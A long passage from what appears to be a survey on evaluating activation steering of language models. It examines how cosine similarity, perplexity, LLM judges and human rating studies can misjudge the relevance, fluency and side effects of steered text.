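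A high cosine similarity can't distinguish a continuation that develops the prompt from one that contradicts it or mixes up the people in it. This is less serious for relevance than for fact-checking, because a continuation that contradicts its prompt may still be on topic. Fine-tuning can help, but it can also make the encoder worse at search. After Truong and colleagues trained their encoder on negated sentences, the similarity between "real" and "a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, and the encoder's average score on general search tasks fell from 43 to 36.

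### Could the similarities be arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved a result that seems to undermine cosine similarity altogether. They studied linear models that recommend items to users. Such a model has a vector for each user and each item and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors, which is the numerator in the formula for cosine similarity.

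Suppose two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. A user with the vector (3, 2) has dot products of 5 and 1 with them. Multiplying the first entry of every item by 3 and dividing the first entry of every user by 3 changes the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the user to (1, 2). The dot products are still 5 and 1, so the model makes the same predictions, but the cosine similarity between the items is now 0.8.

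Steck and colleagues showed that one common training objective does not constrain this stretching, so the similarities depend on which of many equally good solutions training reaches. Another common objective has a unique solution. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect similar or larger problems in deep networks. One remedy they suggest is to train the model on cosine similarity itself.

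The developers of all-mpnet-base-v2 did train it on cosine similarity, as the loss above shows. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, argues that the ambiguity disappears when training fixes every vector's length at 1, and gives sentence encoders as an example. Stretching one entry would then change the angles and so the loss. Bouhsine also claims that the scores of such encoders "reflect genuine semantic relationships", but this does not follow. Training on cosine similarity optimizes the angles for the training objective, and the negation tests show that meeting this objective is not the same as matching human judgements of meaning.

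### Three comparisons under one name

Only the similarity between prompt and continuation bears on relevance, but the scores Macocco and colleagues use for target effect and monotony can also be misleading.

Broken text can have a higher cosine similarity to the target concept than fluent text. With "carrot" as the concept, the reported scores were 0.54 for the two plain sentences about carrots and 0.60 for the repetitive loop. The sentence about London scored almost exactly 0, and the fairy tale about a rabbit scored 0.22. The highest score, 0.70, went to "What is the sound of the carrot?", probably because one word dominates such a short text.

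A steered model's continuations become more similar to one another when the model gets stuck on one phrase, but also when steering works as intended, because good texts about carrots are more alike than texts on different subjects.

Steering papers also use cosine similarity for purposes other than measuring the relevance of steered text. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) uses a different encoder to remove near-duplicates from its generated statements and test questions. It discards any text whose similarity to one already kept is 0.9 or more. It also compares the average embedding of its questions with that of questions from earlier studies.

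### When restating the prompt beats answering it

Macocco and colleagues give four examples of the similarity between a prompt and its continuation, described here in brief.

| Prompt | Continuation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Narrate a conflict." | Advice about a sport that people play on roller blades | 0.04 |
| "Narrate a journey." | The sun sets over a lake as travellers and athletes pack up | 0.33 |
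| "Tell about an innovation." | Gutenberg's printing press and how people made books before it | 0.49 |
| "Describe a sound" | A long definition of sound as a vibration that the ear detects | 0.66 |

The lowest score is right, because the advice about roller blades doesn't narrate a conflict. But the highest score goes to a text that defines sound in general instead of describing a particular sound. The text about Gutenberg does what its prompt asked, yet it scores 0.17 lower than the text about sound.

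A refusal can also have high similarity to the request because it repeats the request's words. When asked to "Tell a secret", an unsteered, instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B replied, "I don't have secrets to share." Macocco and colleagues cite this as a case where similarity is high although the model did not follow the instruction. Steering that makes a model refuse more often could therefore leave the average similarity unchanged or even raise it.

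Good answers can also score low. A fitting reply to the prompt "Share an observation" might be that the bakery's queue is longest just before it rains. This reply contains nothing close in meaning to "share" or "observation". The prompt specifies a kind of text but no subject, so the encoder has almost no topic to match.

The problem is worst with very short prompts like these. A film review of several sentences mentions actors, a plot and a setting, so a continuation about a different film should score lower. Even then, a continuation that copies the prompt gets the highest possible score, because any text has a similarity of 1 with itself. Copying also lowers perplexity, as with the continuation that repeated the phone-menu sentence, so a useless reply can do well on both measures.

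### What a score says about one text

Macocco and colleagues also grouped the continuations by the LLM judge's rating for instruction following and computed the average similarity in each group.

| Judge's rating | Average similarity to the prompt | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 0.152 | 0.114 |
| 1 (weakly related) | 0.335 | 0.192 |
| 2 (clearly related) | 0.496 | 0.169 |

Average cosine similarity rises with the relevance rating, but the scores for different ratings overlap widely. If the scores for each rating roughly follow a bell curve, about one in six texts with the top rating scores below the average for the middle rating, and about one in five texts with the middle rating scores above the average for the top.

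Most texts with a similarity of 0.33 probably had the top rating, because the judge gave that rating to 72% of all texts. This is so even though 0.33 almost equals the average for texts with the middle rating. If the other two ratings share the remaining 28% equally, then under the same bell-curve assumption about 70% of the texts that score 0.33 would have a rating of 2, 20% a rating of 1 and 10% a rating of 0. These shares are close to those for all texts (72%, 14% and 14%), so knowing that a text scores 0.33 barely helps to guess its rating.

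An average over many texts is much more precise. With a standard deviation of 0.17, the average of 1,000 independent continuations has a standard error of about 0.005. Across steering methods, the averages follow the judge's ratings fairly closely. But averaging removes only random scatter, so if one method produces more refusals or definitions than another, its average stays too high however many texts there are.

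The table may also make cosine similarity look like a better measure of relevance than it is, because the judge, like the encoder, can reward a text for restating the prompt. When both do, their agreement is not evidence of relevance. Macocco and colleagues rated texts themselves and found many definitions that they considered weak answers but that the judge had given full marks.

### When successful steering lowers the score

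Even a perfect encoder would give a lower score when the steering task itself requires a departure from the prompt. A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Suppose the prompt's topic and the target topic are unrelated, so their embeddings *p* and *w* are at right angles, and both have length 1. A continuation that is entirely about the prompt's topic has the embedding *p* and a similarity of 1 with the prompt. One that gives both topics equal weight has the embedding *p* + *w*, and its similarity to the prompt is 1/√2, or 0.71. If the new topic has twice the weight, the similarity is 1/√5, or 0.45. More generally, for any continuation *c*,

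$$\cos(c, p)^2 + \cos(c, w)^2 \le 1$$

so similarity to the prompt and similarity to the target can't both be close to 1.

Real texts usually stay well below this limit. The texts that Macocco and colleagues' judge rated highest average 0.50 for similarity to the prompt and 0.39 for similarity to the concept. The squares of these scores sum to only 0.40, so under the limit a rise in one score need not lower the other. But adding material about weddings tends to move the embedding away from the prompt. Reversing a prompt's sentiment can have a similar effect, and similarity to the prompt fell under steering in Turner and colleagues' film-review task. This drop should be smaller with an encoder that is largely insensitive to negation, because it gives "I enjoyed it" and "I didn't enjoy it" similar embeddings.

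Researchers met the same conflict earlier in style transfer, the task of rewriting a sentence in another style or sentiment while keeping its content. *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) proposed using the cosine similarity between the old and new sentences to measure how well a rewrite keeps the content. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a common measure of word overlap penalizes the changes the task requires. They trained a simple classifier to find the words that carry the style, replaced those words with a placeholder, and then compared the sentences. When "incompetent" becomes "amazing" in a restaurant review, both words are replaced with the same placeholder, so the change no longer counts against the rewrite. Using placeholders also made human raters more consistent in judging content. Their kappa rose from 0.17 to 0.30, which is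 still low.

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, asked why similarity scores had agreed reasonably well with human judgement in earlier studies. They suspected that successful rewrites in the test data tended to be good in every respect, which would let a poor measure of content appear to work. They built 500 test cases in which one rewrite kept the content but changed the style a lot, and the other stayed close to the original wording but contained an error. In one of the erroneous rewrites, the Chinese president has lunch with Brazil's first lady instead of its president. Many similarity measures had no correlation with human ratings of content on this test set. They conclude that a measure of content has to take the requested change into account.

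The objection to using cosine similarity as a measure of relevance is stronger for continuations than for rewrites. A rewrite should keep the content of its source, so high similarity is at least part of the aim, but a continuation should add something new. When steering towards a topic such as weddings, it could help to mask words like "bride" and "wedding" before computing the similarity. However, this would leave in other wedding content, such as lace, vows and a three-tier cake. Masking words is also less suited to sentiment, which often depends on whole sentences.

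### A floor and a ceiling

A raw similarity of 0.33 means different things for different encoders, because their scores fall in different ranges. In Cao's test, the E5 encoders gave scores between 0.6 and 1 even to pairs that people had rated as dissimilar. A score of 0.33 would be very low for those encoders, but with all-mpnet-base-v2 it is twice the average for texts that Macocco and colleagues' judge labeled unrelated.

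To interpret the number, researchers can measure a floor and a ceiling with the same encoder and prompts. For the floor, they pair each continuation with a randomly chosen other prompt and average the similarities. For the ceiling, they have people write continuations of the same prompts. The position between the two is

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor were 0.05 and the ceiling 0.45, a score of 0.33 would be 70% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. If the floor were 0.30 because all the prompts were alike, the same score would be only 20% of the way.

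The floor, which is the average similarity after shuffling the prompts, needs to be measured separately for each steering method because steering can change it. If a steered model writes the same wedding paragraph after every prompt, shuffling the prompts leaves its average similarity unchanged, which shows that the continuations don't depend on the prompts. If steering instead lowers the average similarity from 0.40 to 0.30 and the shuffled average from 0.15 to 0.05, the gap is still 0.25. By this measure, the continuations match their own prompts as well as before, and the lower raw score probably reflects the added topic.

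The ceiling should also reflect the steering task. If people continue the prompts and mention weddings, their average shows how much similarity a competent writer loses by including the topic. Turner and colleagues compare against the unsteered model, which can't show this because it doesn't have to mention weddings.

As with perplexity, the value for human-written text is a reference point, and a higher value isn't necessarily better. A steered model that scores well above people may be restating its prompts. On an open prompt such as "Tell a story", people's stories may be hardly closer to that prompt than to other prompts, and then cosine similarity can't measure their relevance to it.

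## Why does editing a model's internals produce text that misleads these scores?

Strong activation steering can make a model produce text that people rarely write, such as a paragraph that just repeats the word "carrot" or a cheerful summary of bad news. Perplexity and cosine similarity can miss this damage. Researchers only partly understand how it arises. They have tested a few explanations, but others are still plausible guesses.

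### A vector is not a hidden prompt

The model computes a prompt's activations layer by layer, as it did for every text in training. Even an odd prompt therefore gives the later layers the kind of activations they received in training. Steering adds a vector directly to the activations, so the later layers receive a sum that may not match the activations of any real text.

In the fictional model with one number per position, the example's words had values between 5 and 36. A wedding vector with a strength of 100 would raise the value for "I" from 20 to 3,620. When Turner and colleagues used a strength of 100 in GPT-2-XL, the continuation included "I don't know what i n the being of it".

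Another experiment tested whether a steering vector merely acts like an extra word in the prompt. A vector computed from "Anger" minus "Calm" at layer 20 made GPT-2-XL's continuations angrier. The difference between the two words before the first layer had processed them had little or no effect when added at layer 20. The difference taken just before layer 2 had a clear effect, but a smaller one than the layer-20 vector. This suggests that the vector depends on what the early layers compute, not just on the words. However, activations are much smaller in early layers, so the early differences may have been too small to do much.

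*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) proposes that steering damages its summaries by producing activations unfamiliar to the model, but it doesn't measure how far the activations strayed from normal. It also tests skipping the steering vector at any token where the activations already lay further in the target direction than the average positive example. In Gemma 3 4B, this reduced the damage to the text but usually weakened the target effect too. The result fits the proposed explanation but doesn't establish it, because it also fits any other explanation in which less steering does less damage. A better test would compare selective steering with a lower constant strength that has the same target effect.

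*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 steering methods on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. One method adds a vector, the difference between the average activations for texts with and without a concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, this vector raised the smaller model's concept score by 0.31, both for English instructions and for instructions in four other languages, but it lowered fluency by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the other languages. Prompting the model to mention the concept lowered fluency by only 0.02 in English and not at all in the other languages. The damage therefore depends on the text being steered as well as on the vector. Unfamiliar activations could explain this, but Yang and colleagues did not measure them either.

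### How a push becomes a loop

Many methods apply the vector again at every new token. Even when a method changes only the start of the prompt, each steered word becomes part of the context for the next one.

Suppose the word "wedding" has a 1% chance of coming next, and the vector multiplies its odds by 10, raising the chance to about 9%. Suppose also that each "wedding" already in the text doubles the odds. After one occurrence the chance is 17%, after two it is 29%, and after four it is 62%. Without the vector, the word would take about 100 tokens to first appear, so a loop would rarely start.

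The numbers are invented, but both parts of the process are real. Steering makes words about the target more likely, and Holtzman and colleagues showed that repetition makes further repetition more likely. Nobody has shown how much each part contributes in these steering experiments. Switching the vector off halfway through a continuation would help to separate them, because a loop that continued would no longer depend on the vector.

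Sampling settings also affect what the damage looks like. Turner and colleagues penalized repeated tokens, which may be why their strongest wedding vector produced broken English rather than an endless loop.

### What goes wrong in the text

The table shows how each kind of output should affect the two scores, compared with ordinary text from the same model. These are expectations based on how the scores work, not measurements.

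| Steered output | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a word or phrase | falls | usually falls |
| Reads well but drops the prompt | little change | falls |
| Forces the topic into a relevant text | little change | falls slightly |
| Reads well but has false content | little change | little change |
| Changes in an unrelated trait | little change | little change |
| Is garbled without repeating itself | rises | varies |
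| Shows no effect of steering | little change | little change |

Steering can make a model repeat itself. Macocco and colleagues report that SmolLM3-3B, when steered towards "carrot", wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" again and again. The repeated word need not be the target. Braun and colleagues had a small Llama model summarize an article about household energy bills. When they steered it strongly towards toxic language, it repeated one swear word. When they steered it strongly the other way, it wrote long runs of "and". Runs like these can pass both a toxicity check and a perplexity check. The type-token ratio would catch both kinds of repetition.

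Steered text can be grammatical but no longer fit the prompt. Turner and colleagues steered a model with a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation. Given the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", the model continued with "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". The continuation drops the friend and turns the speaker into a presenter.

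In another example, the vector came from "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and its opposite. The prompt described a rock flying towards a child and ended with "and so sadly the rock". The model continued with "was never talked about", followed by a story about a family secret. It wrote about silence instead of leaving out the injury. Turner and colleagues present this as a success. They chose each of these examples as the best of three, so typical outputs may be worse.

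Editing a model's internals can force a word into text where it doesn't belong. When asked to narrate a journey, one model in Macocco and colleagues' experiment described a sunset "casting a warm glow over the skates". One strange word hardly changes the perplexity of a long sentence, and most of the text still concerns a journey, so it can still score as fluent and relevant.

Some benchmarks encourage such insertions. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used set of steering tests, and Yang and colleagues reuse its templates. The template for positive training examples calls for text related to the concept, even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent. A vector computed from such examples could capture the awkwardness along with the concept, although neither paper tests this.

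Turner and colleagues made a vector from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France". The steered model then continued an opening about where people flock to see the tower with "the Vatican". The falsehood was intended, and it shows that steering can make text false with little loss of fluency. The unsteered model gave a square in Paris but also said the tower was a gift from the United States, so a count of false statements needs an unsteered baseline.

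Steering the tone of a summary can unintentionally make its content false. One article reported that the airline Finnair had faced criticism after denying that it flew over Ukraine. A small Llama model, steered towards positive sentiment, wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. Such a summary mentions the same airline, country and events as the article, so its embedding should stay close to the article's.

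Steering Qwen3-32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, but steering it towards negative sentiment did not make them noticeably more toxic. Braun and colleagues found no other clear interaction among the four properties they tested until the text degraded. Neither perplexity nor cosine similarity measures unintended changes in other properties, so researchers have to test for them separately.

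Some steering vectors fail without damaging the text. When Turner and colleagues used "Love" alone, without subtracting "Hate", the vector no longer turned "I hate you because" into a compliment. The model continued with "you're a jerk. You are the worst person I've ever met". Both scores should be good because this text is fluent and fits the prompt, even though the steering failed. Perplexity can catch failures that garble the text, such as when a vector meant to make the model shout after the word "goose" instead produced "in thewannabe I'm going to get my hands up".

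### What happens as the strength increases

Braun and colleagues steered summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 texts per setting, at strengths from −5 to 5, where negative strengths steer away from the property. They measured quality by perplexity, the share of word pairs in a summary that are distinct, and the summary's similarity to one written by a person.

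In every model, quality fell sharply at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, and for some properties it fell sooner. In Llama 8B, similarity to the human summaries stayed stable for sentiment strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, but it fell substantially once the toxicity strength exceeded 1. Toxic language appeared only at about 2, when the text was already breaking down. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training counteracts the vector until the vector is strong enough to overwhelm the model, but they did not test this by comparison with a model that had no safety training.

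They also had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, rate summaries from one series of strengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive strengths made the text simpler, which suggests that the target property was readability.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Share of different word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
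| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

A steering strength of 0.5 gave the full gain in simplicity with almost no harm to the text. Raising it to 2 more than halved the fluency rating and made the text less simple. At 5, the summaries were less simple than without steering, probably because broken text is hard to read. The share of different word pairs fell along with fluency. In Llama 8B, this share was more sensitive than perplexity to steering at moderate strengths.

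Braun and colleagues describe a decline in two stages, with the model first inventing facts that suit the target and later falling into loops. The ratings above do not show that order, since fluency fell further than faithfulness between 1 and 2. However, Braun and colleagues say invention is less of a problem for readability than for sentiment, where the target can conflict with the facts.

In a hand count of news summaries that contradicted their source, steering Llama 1B towards negative sentiment raised the number from 4 to 10 out of 25, and steering its readability in the negative direction raised it from 4 to 7. In Llama 8B, the numbers rose from 1 to 3 and from 1 to 2. All four counts rose, but with 25 summaries per setting, even the rise from 4 to 10 could be due to chance. The gap between sentiment and readability is smaller still, so the evidence that their effects differ is weak.

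Adding a prompt can reduce the steering strength needed. In Gemma 3 12B, the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to shift sentiment by half a point on a scale from −1 to 1. With a matching instruction in the prompt, 0.5 was enough. Prompting by itself had little effect on text quality. At the same strength, the combination damaged the text more than the vector alone did, so the benefit comes from using a weaker vector.

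Many papers report only one strength, which hides this pattern. Wu and colleagues have a judge score each response from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. They combine the scores with the harmonic mean:

$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\text{concept}} + \frac{1}{\text{relevance}} + \frac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

For each concept, the best steering strength is chosen on five instructions and tested on five others. The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0, so a loop about carrots can't get a high overall score from its concept score alone. But a response that barely mentions the concept (scores of 1, 2 and 2) gets the same overall score, 1.5, as one that partly ignores the instruction (2, 1 and 2). A reader who sees only the overall score can't tell which of these happened as the strength rose.

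### Wrong answers from Auto Steer

It is hard to say how much worse steering has made a continuation of "Tell a story" for the reader. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) used exam questions instead in *Mind the Performance Gap*, so they could count wrong answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from Goodfire. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples with and without that behaviour. It then looks for features that distinguish them. These features are directions in the model's activations that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to identify. Auto Steer calculates new values for several of the features and applies them while the model writes.

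Sprejer and colleagues took three questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and asked Llama 8B and 70B to reason before answering. They tried 14 behaviours under four conditions, which gave 9,576 responses per model. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and condition | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
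| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one, and the damage varied by behaviour. When the smaller model was steered to be educational, its accuracy fell from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing among four options would give. Being educational doesn't conflict with answering an exam question, and prompting for the same 14 behaviours did not lower overall accuracy. Both points support Sprejer and colleagues' view that the editing, not the requested behaviour,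 causes most of the damage.

They go further and conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. Less coherent responses were wrong more often, but the correlation was only about 0.3. They also marked any response without the required answer tag as wrong, and incoherent responses often lacked it. Part of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from responses that never properly stated an answer.

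Sprejer and colleagues tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might do less harm. They also didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings. The measured drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the judge, however, and perplexity and cosine similarity are poorly suited to detect it, because a fluent explanation on the right subject can still end with the wrong answer.

### Side effects that an average hides

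*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined steering against social stereotypes. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones, and aggregate scores did not show the difference. A score that counts only how many outputs changed, for example, would be the same in both cases. The paper hypothesises, but does not test, that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps with others.

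An average across several side effects can also hide differences between them. Yang and colleagues combine 11 measures, including fluency, relevance, exam accuracy and social bias, each scaled by its possible range. One learned method had an average loss of 0.11 on the smaller Gemma model. In a separate test with English instructions at the same strength, relevance fell by 24% of its range and fluency by only 3%. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer the question would care much more about the drop in relevance than about the average.

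### When steering leaves the text intact

Weak steering often does little harm, as the readability ratings at 0.5 show. Yang and colleagues found that some vectors at low strength even slightly improved scores on tasks unrelated to their target, although side effects generally grew with the target effect. To test whether any small disturbance would do the same, they reversed the vectors and repeated the MMLU test on the smaller Gemma model. The gains disappeared or became losses, so the direction mattered. They suggest that the target concepts overlap with abilities MMLU requires. The reversal result fits this explanation but doesn't identify those abilities.

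Some models hardly respond to the vector. Macocco and colleagues steered the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. In the instruction-tuned versions, three activation-steering methods barely raised the concept score, though the text was almost perfectly fluent and followed the prompt. Asked to "Imagine a world", such a model described a convincing world but left out the target concept. Reducing toxicity worked somewhat better, with at least a mild effect in most cases.

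This resistance can make a steering method look safe. If the vector has no effect, perplexity and similarity to the prompt stay close to their unsteered values, so a paper that reports only these two scores could present the failure as steering without side effects.

But instruction tuning doesn't always protect a model from steering. Yang and colleagues also used instruction-tuned models, and their most effective methods raised the concept score by more than 1 point out of 2. They edited different models, mostly at a different place in the network, and tried many strengths for most methods. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

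The effect of model size is just as unclear. Macocco and colleagues found that activation steering added concepts less effectively in larger models, and they suggest that larger models have stronger default tendencies. Braun and colleagues found that larger models were easier to steer and were damaged less, perhaps because their extra layers can compensate for the change. Neither group tested its explanation.

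## What do human raters add, and how should a rating study be designed?

Human raters can report things that perplexity and cosine similarity don't measure, such as whether a text makes sense or sounds angrier than intended. But the results depend on how researchers word the questions, what else the raters read and how many people take part.

### Rating emotion and comprehensibility

*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, by Diaoulé Diallo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, tests steering towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. The researchers used a variant of Meta's Llama 3 8B that had responded well to steering in early trials. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over Reddit comments expressing it, then subtracted the average for the other categories. They added this vector at every layer, at eight strengths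 from 0 to 0.35. Stronger settings had often ruined the text in the early trials.

The model wrote one text for each combination of 19 prompts, six emotions and eight strengths. Diallo and colleagues recruited 227 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded 37 who failed a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. That left 190 native English speakers, ten for each prompt. Each person read 48 texts in random order and rated every text from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility.

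The table shows the average ratings for three of the emotions. "Clear" stands for comprehensibility.

| Strength | Anger | Clear | Disgust | Clear | Fear | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Joy and sadness ratings also rose, peaking at a strength of 0.30, but surprise fell slightly, from 1.47 to 1.18. Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which hardly affects comprehensibility. At that strength, however, ratings for the three emotions in the table had risen by only about a third of their eventual gains. Raising the strength from 0.25 to 0.35 added only 0.3 points to disgust and lowered comprehensibility by 1.9.

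At a strength of 0, the six texts for each prompt were identical, so every participant rated the same text six times. The average joy rating for these texts ranged from 2.39 to 2.57. Differences of up to about 0.2 between conditions may therefore be noise.

The raters also noticed emotions that steering had not targeted. When the target was anger, the average rating for disgust rose from 0.70 to 2.68, though anger stayed higher. On the same texts, an automatic emotion classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just above 0.5. The classifier's probabilities must sum to 1 across the emotions, so a higher score for one means lower scores for others, whereas the raters could give high ratings to both anger and disgust.

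### Effect sizes and agreement

Diallo and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, which is the variance a factor explains divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance. Steering strength had a larger effect on comprehensibility (0.488) than on any emotion, including disgust (0.291) and fear (0.113).

The paper's abstract gives larger figures, 0.616 for disgust and 0.540 for fear, in a sentence about steering strength, but those figures measure the effect of the choice of target emotion. They show that texts steered towards disgust got higher disgust ratings than texts steered towards other emotions, not how much a higher strength added. The figures for strength understate what strength adds when disgust is the target, because they average over all six targets, and steering towards joy makes a text express less disgust.

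These tests treat the 190 participants as independent, but there were only 19 texts for each combination of emotion and strength. The results should hold for other people reading the same texts, but are less certain to hold for other prompts.

To measure agreement, Diallo and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between texts instead of differences between raters or chance. For a single rater, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 for five of the emotions and was 0.05 for surprise. For the average of ten raters, it was 0.71 to 0.87 for the five and 0.28 for surprise. Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel. If one rater has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of about

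$$\frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between two individual raters is *r* = 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.87. The "high" agreement in the abstract is therefore agreement between averages, and a single person's rating is much less informative about a text. Diallo and colleagues report no agreement for comprehensibility, the rating closest to fluency.

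### What the correlation of 0.776 measures

According to the abstract, human and automatic ratings of quality agreed strongly, with an average correlation of 0.776 (range 0.157 to 0.985). But the correlations in the results section are for emotion, not quality. For each emotion, Diallo and colleagues correlated the average human rating with the average emotion classifier score across the eight strengths, so each correlation is calculated from eight pairs of numbers.

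| Target emotion | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.985 |
| Fear | 0.973 |
| Sadness | 0.971 |
| Joy | 0.813 |
| Anger | 0.758 |
| Surprise | 0.157 |

The average correlation of 0.776 hides the low value for surprise. Without surprise, the average would be 0.90. A researcher who relied on the overall average might use the classifier for surprise, where its scores hardly track the human ratings. Neither people nor the classifier detected much change in surprise, though, and when both sets of scores barely change, the correlation between them is mostly noise, so the low value doesn't show that they disagreed.

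The high correlations are also weaker evidence for the classifier than they appear, because steering strength itself has a correlation of 0.97 with the human ratings for both disgust and fear. A program that ignored the text and returned the steering strength would have done about as well as the classifier. Correlations like these can't show whether a classifier would correctly rank two texts generated at the same strength.

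Diallo and colleagues prompted the Llama model that had written the texts to rate their clarity and logic, then compared its scores with the human comprehensibility ratings. Both began to fall at about the same steering strength, but the paper doesn't report how strongly they correlate. The comparison is therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that automatic scores can replace human ratings of quality.

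### Earlier ratings of steered text

Dathathri and colleagues collected thousands of human judgements for Plug and Play Language Models. They had nine annotators, and each text went to three of them, who did not know which method had produced it. Diallo and colleagues describe their work, which came several years later, as the first systematic human evaluation of activation steering, although Plug and Play Language Models also edit activations.

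Steering for sentiment lowered the average fluency rating by 0.75 points out of 5, while steering for topic lowered it by only 0.21, from 3.60 to 3.39. The drop for sentiment is too large to be chance, since its standard error is about 0.17, given 90 texts per variant and a standard deviation of about 1.1.

Dathathri and colleagues also generated several steered texts, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the one their classifier scored highest. For sentiment, this raised fluency from 2.79 to 3.29 and the share of texts with the right sentiment from 39.6% to 73.7%. Some of the lost fluency therefore came from texts that a simple filter could remove.

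Rimsky and colleagues used human readers more informally when they developed Contrastive Activation Addition. They tried a wide range of steering strengths, and both GPT-4 and human readers judged the text to be worse at the larger ones. The researchers then limited their experiments to smaller strengths. The paper doesn't give the readers' ratings or say how many readers there were, so it confirms that strong steering reduced text quality but doesn't show at what strength the decline began.

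### Which questions to ask

Raters should judge fluency, relevance and target effect separately, because a single quality score is as hard to interpret from a person as from an LLM judge. They also need a definition of each criterion. Diallo and colleagues asked only for "the comprehensibility you would assign to the following text", and they acknowledge that some people may have judged grammar while others judged how dense the ideas were. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, warns that vague criteria can lower agreement between raters and make results harder to reproduce.

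Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, wrote more precise instructions. They had edited activations to make chatbots' writing less recognisable as AI-written, and wanted to know whether it was still good. Their two scales run from 1 to 5:

- **Fluency** depends on how much the faults get in the reader's way. One awkward phrase still earns a 4. A 3 or lower means the reader had to slow down or reread.
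- **Relevance** covers the topic, the kind of text requested and any explicit instructions, such as a required opening.

Grammar doesn't affect the relevance score, and being off topic doesn't lower the fluency score. Steering experiments often cut texts off at a fixed length, so a text doesn't lose points just for ending mid-sentence.

When measuring the target effect, it helps to ask raters about related properties as well as the intended one. Diallo and colleagues could detect disgust in texts steered towards anger only because they asked about all six emotions every time.

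### Single ratings or pairs

Raters can score texts one at a time, or see two side by side and choose the better one. Single ratings show whether a text is acceptable, and they make it easy to compare many methods. But one rater may give a 4 where another would give a 3, and the scores can miss small differences between texts.

Asking raters to choose the better of two texts avoids the problem that some raters score more strictly than others, but it doesn't show whether either text is good. A method that produces gibberish can win every comparison if the other methods' texts are worse. The number of pairs of methods to compare also grows quickly, from 6 for four methods to 45 for ten.

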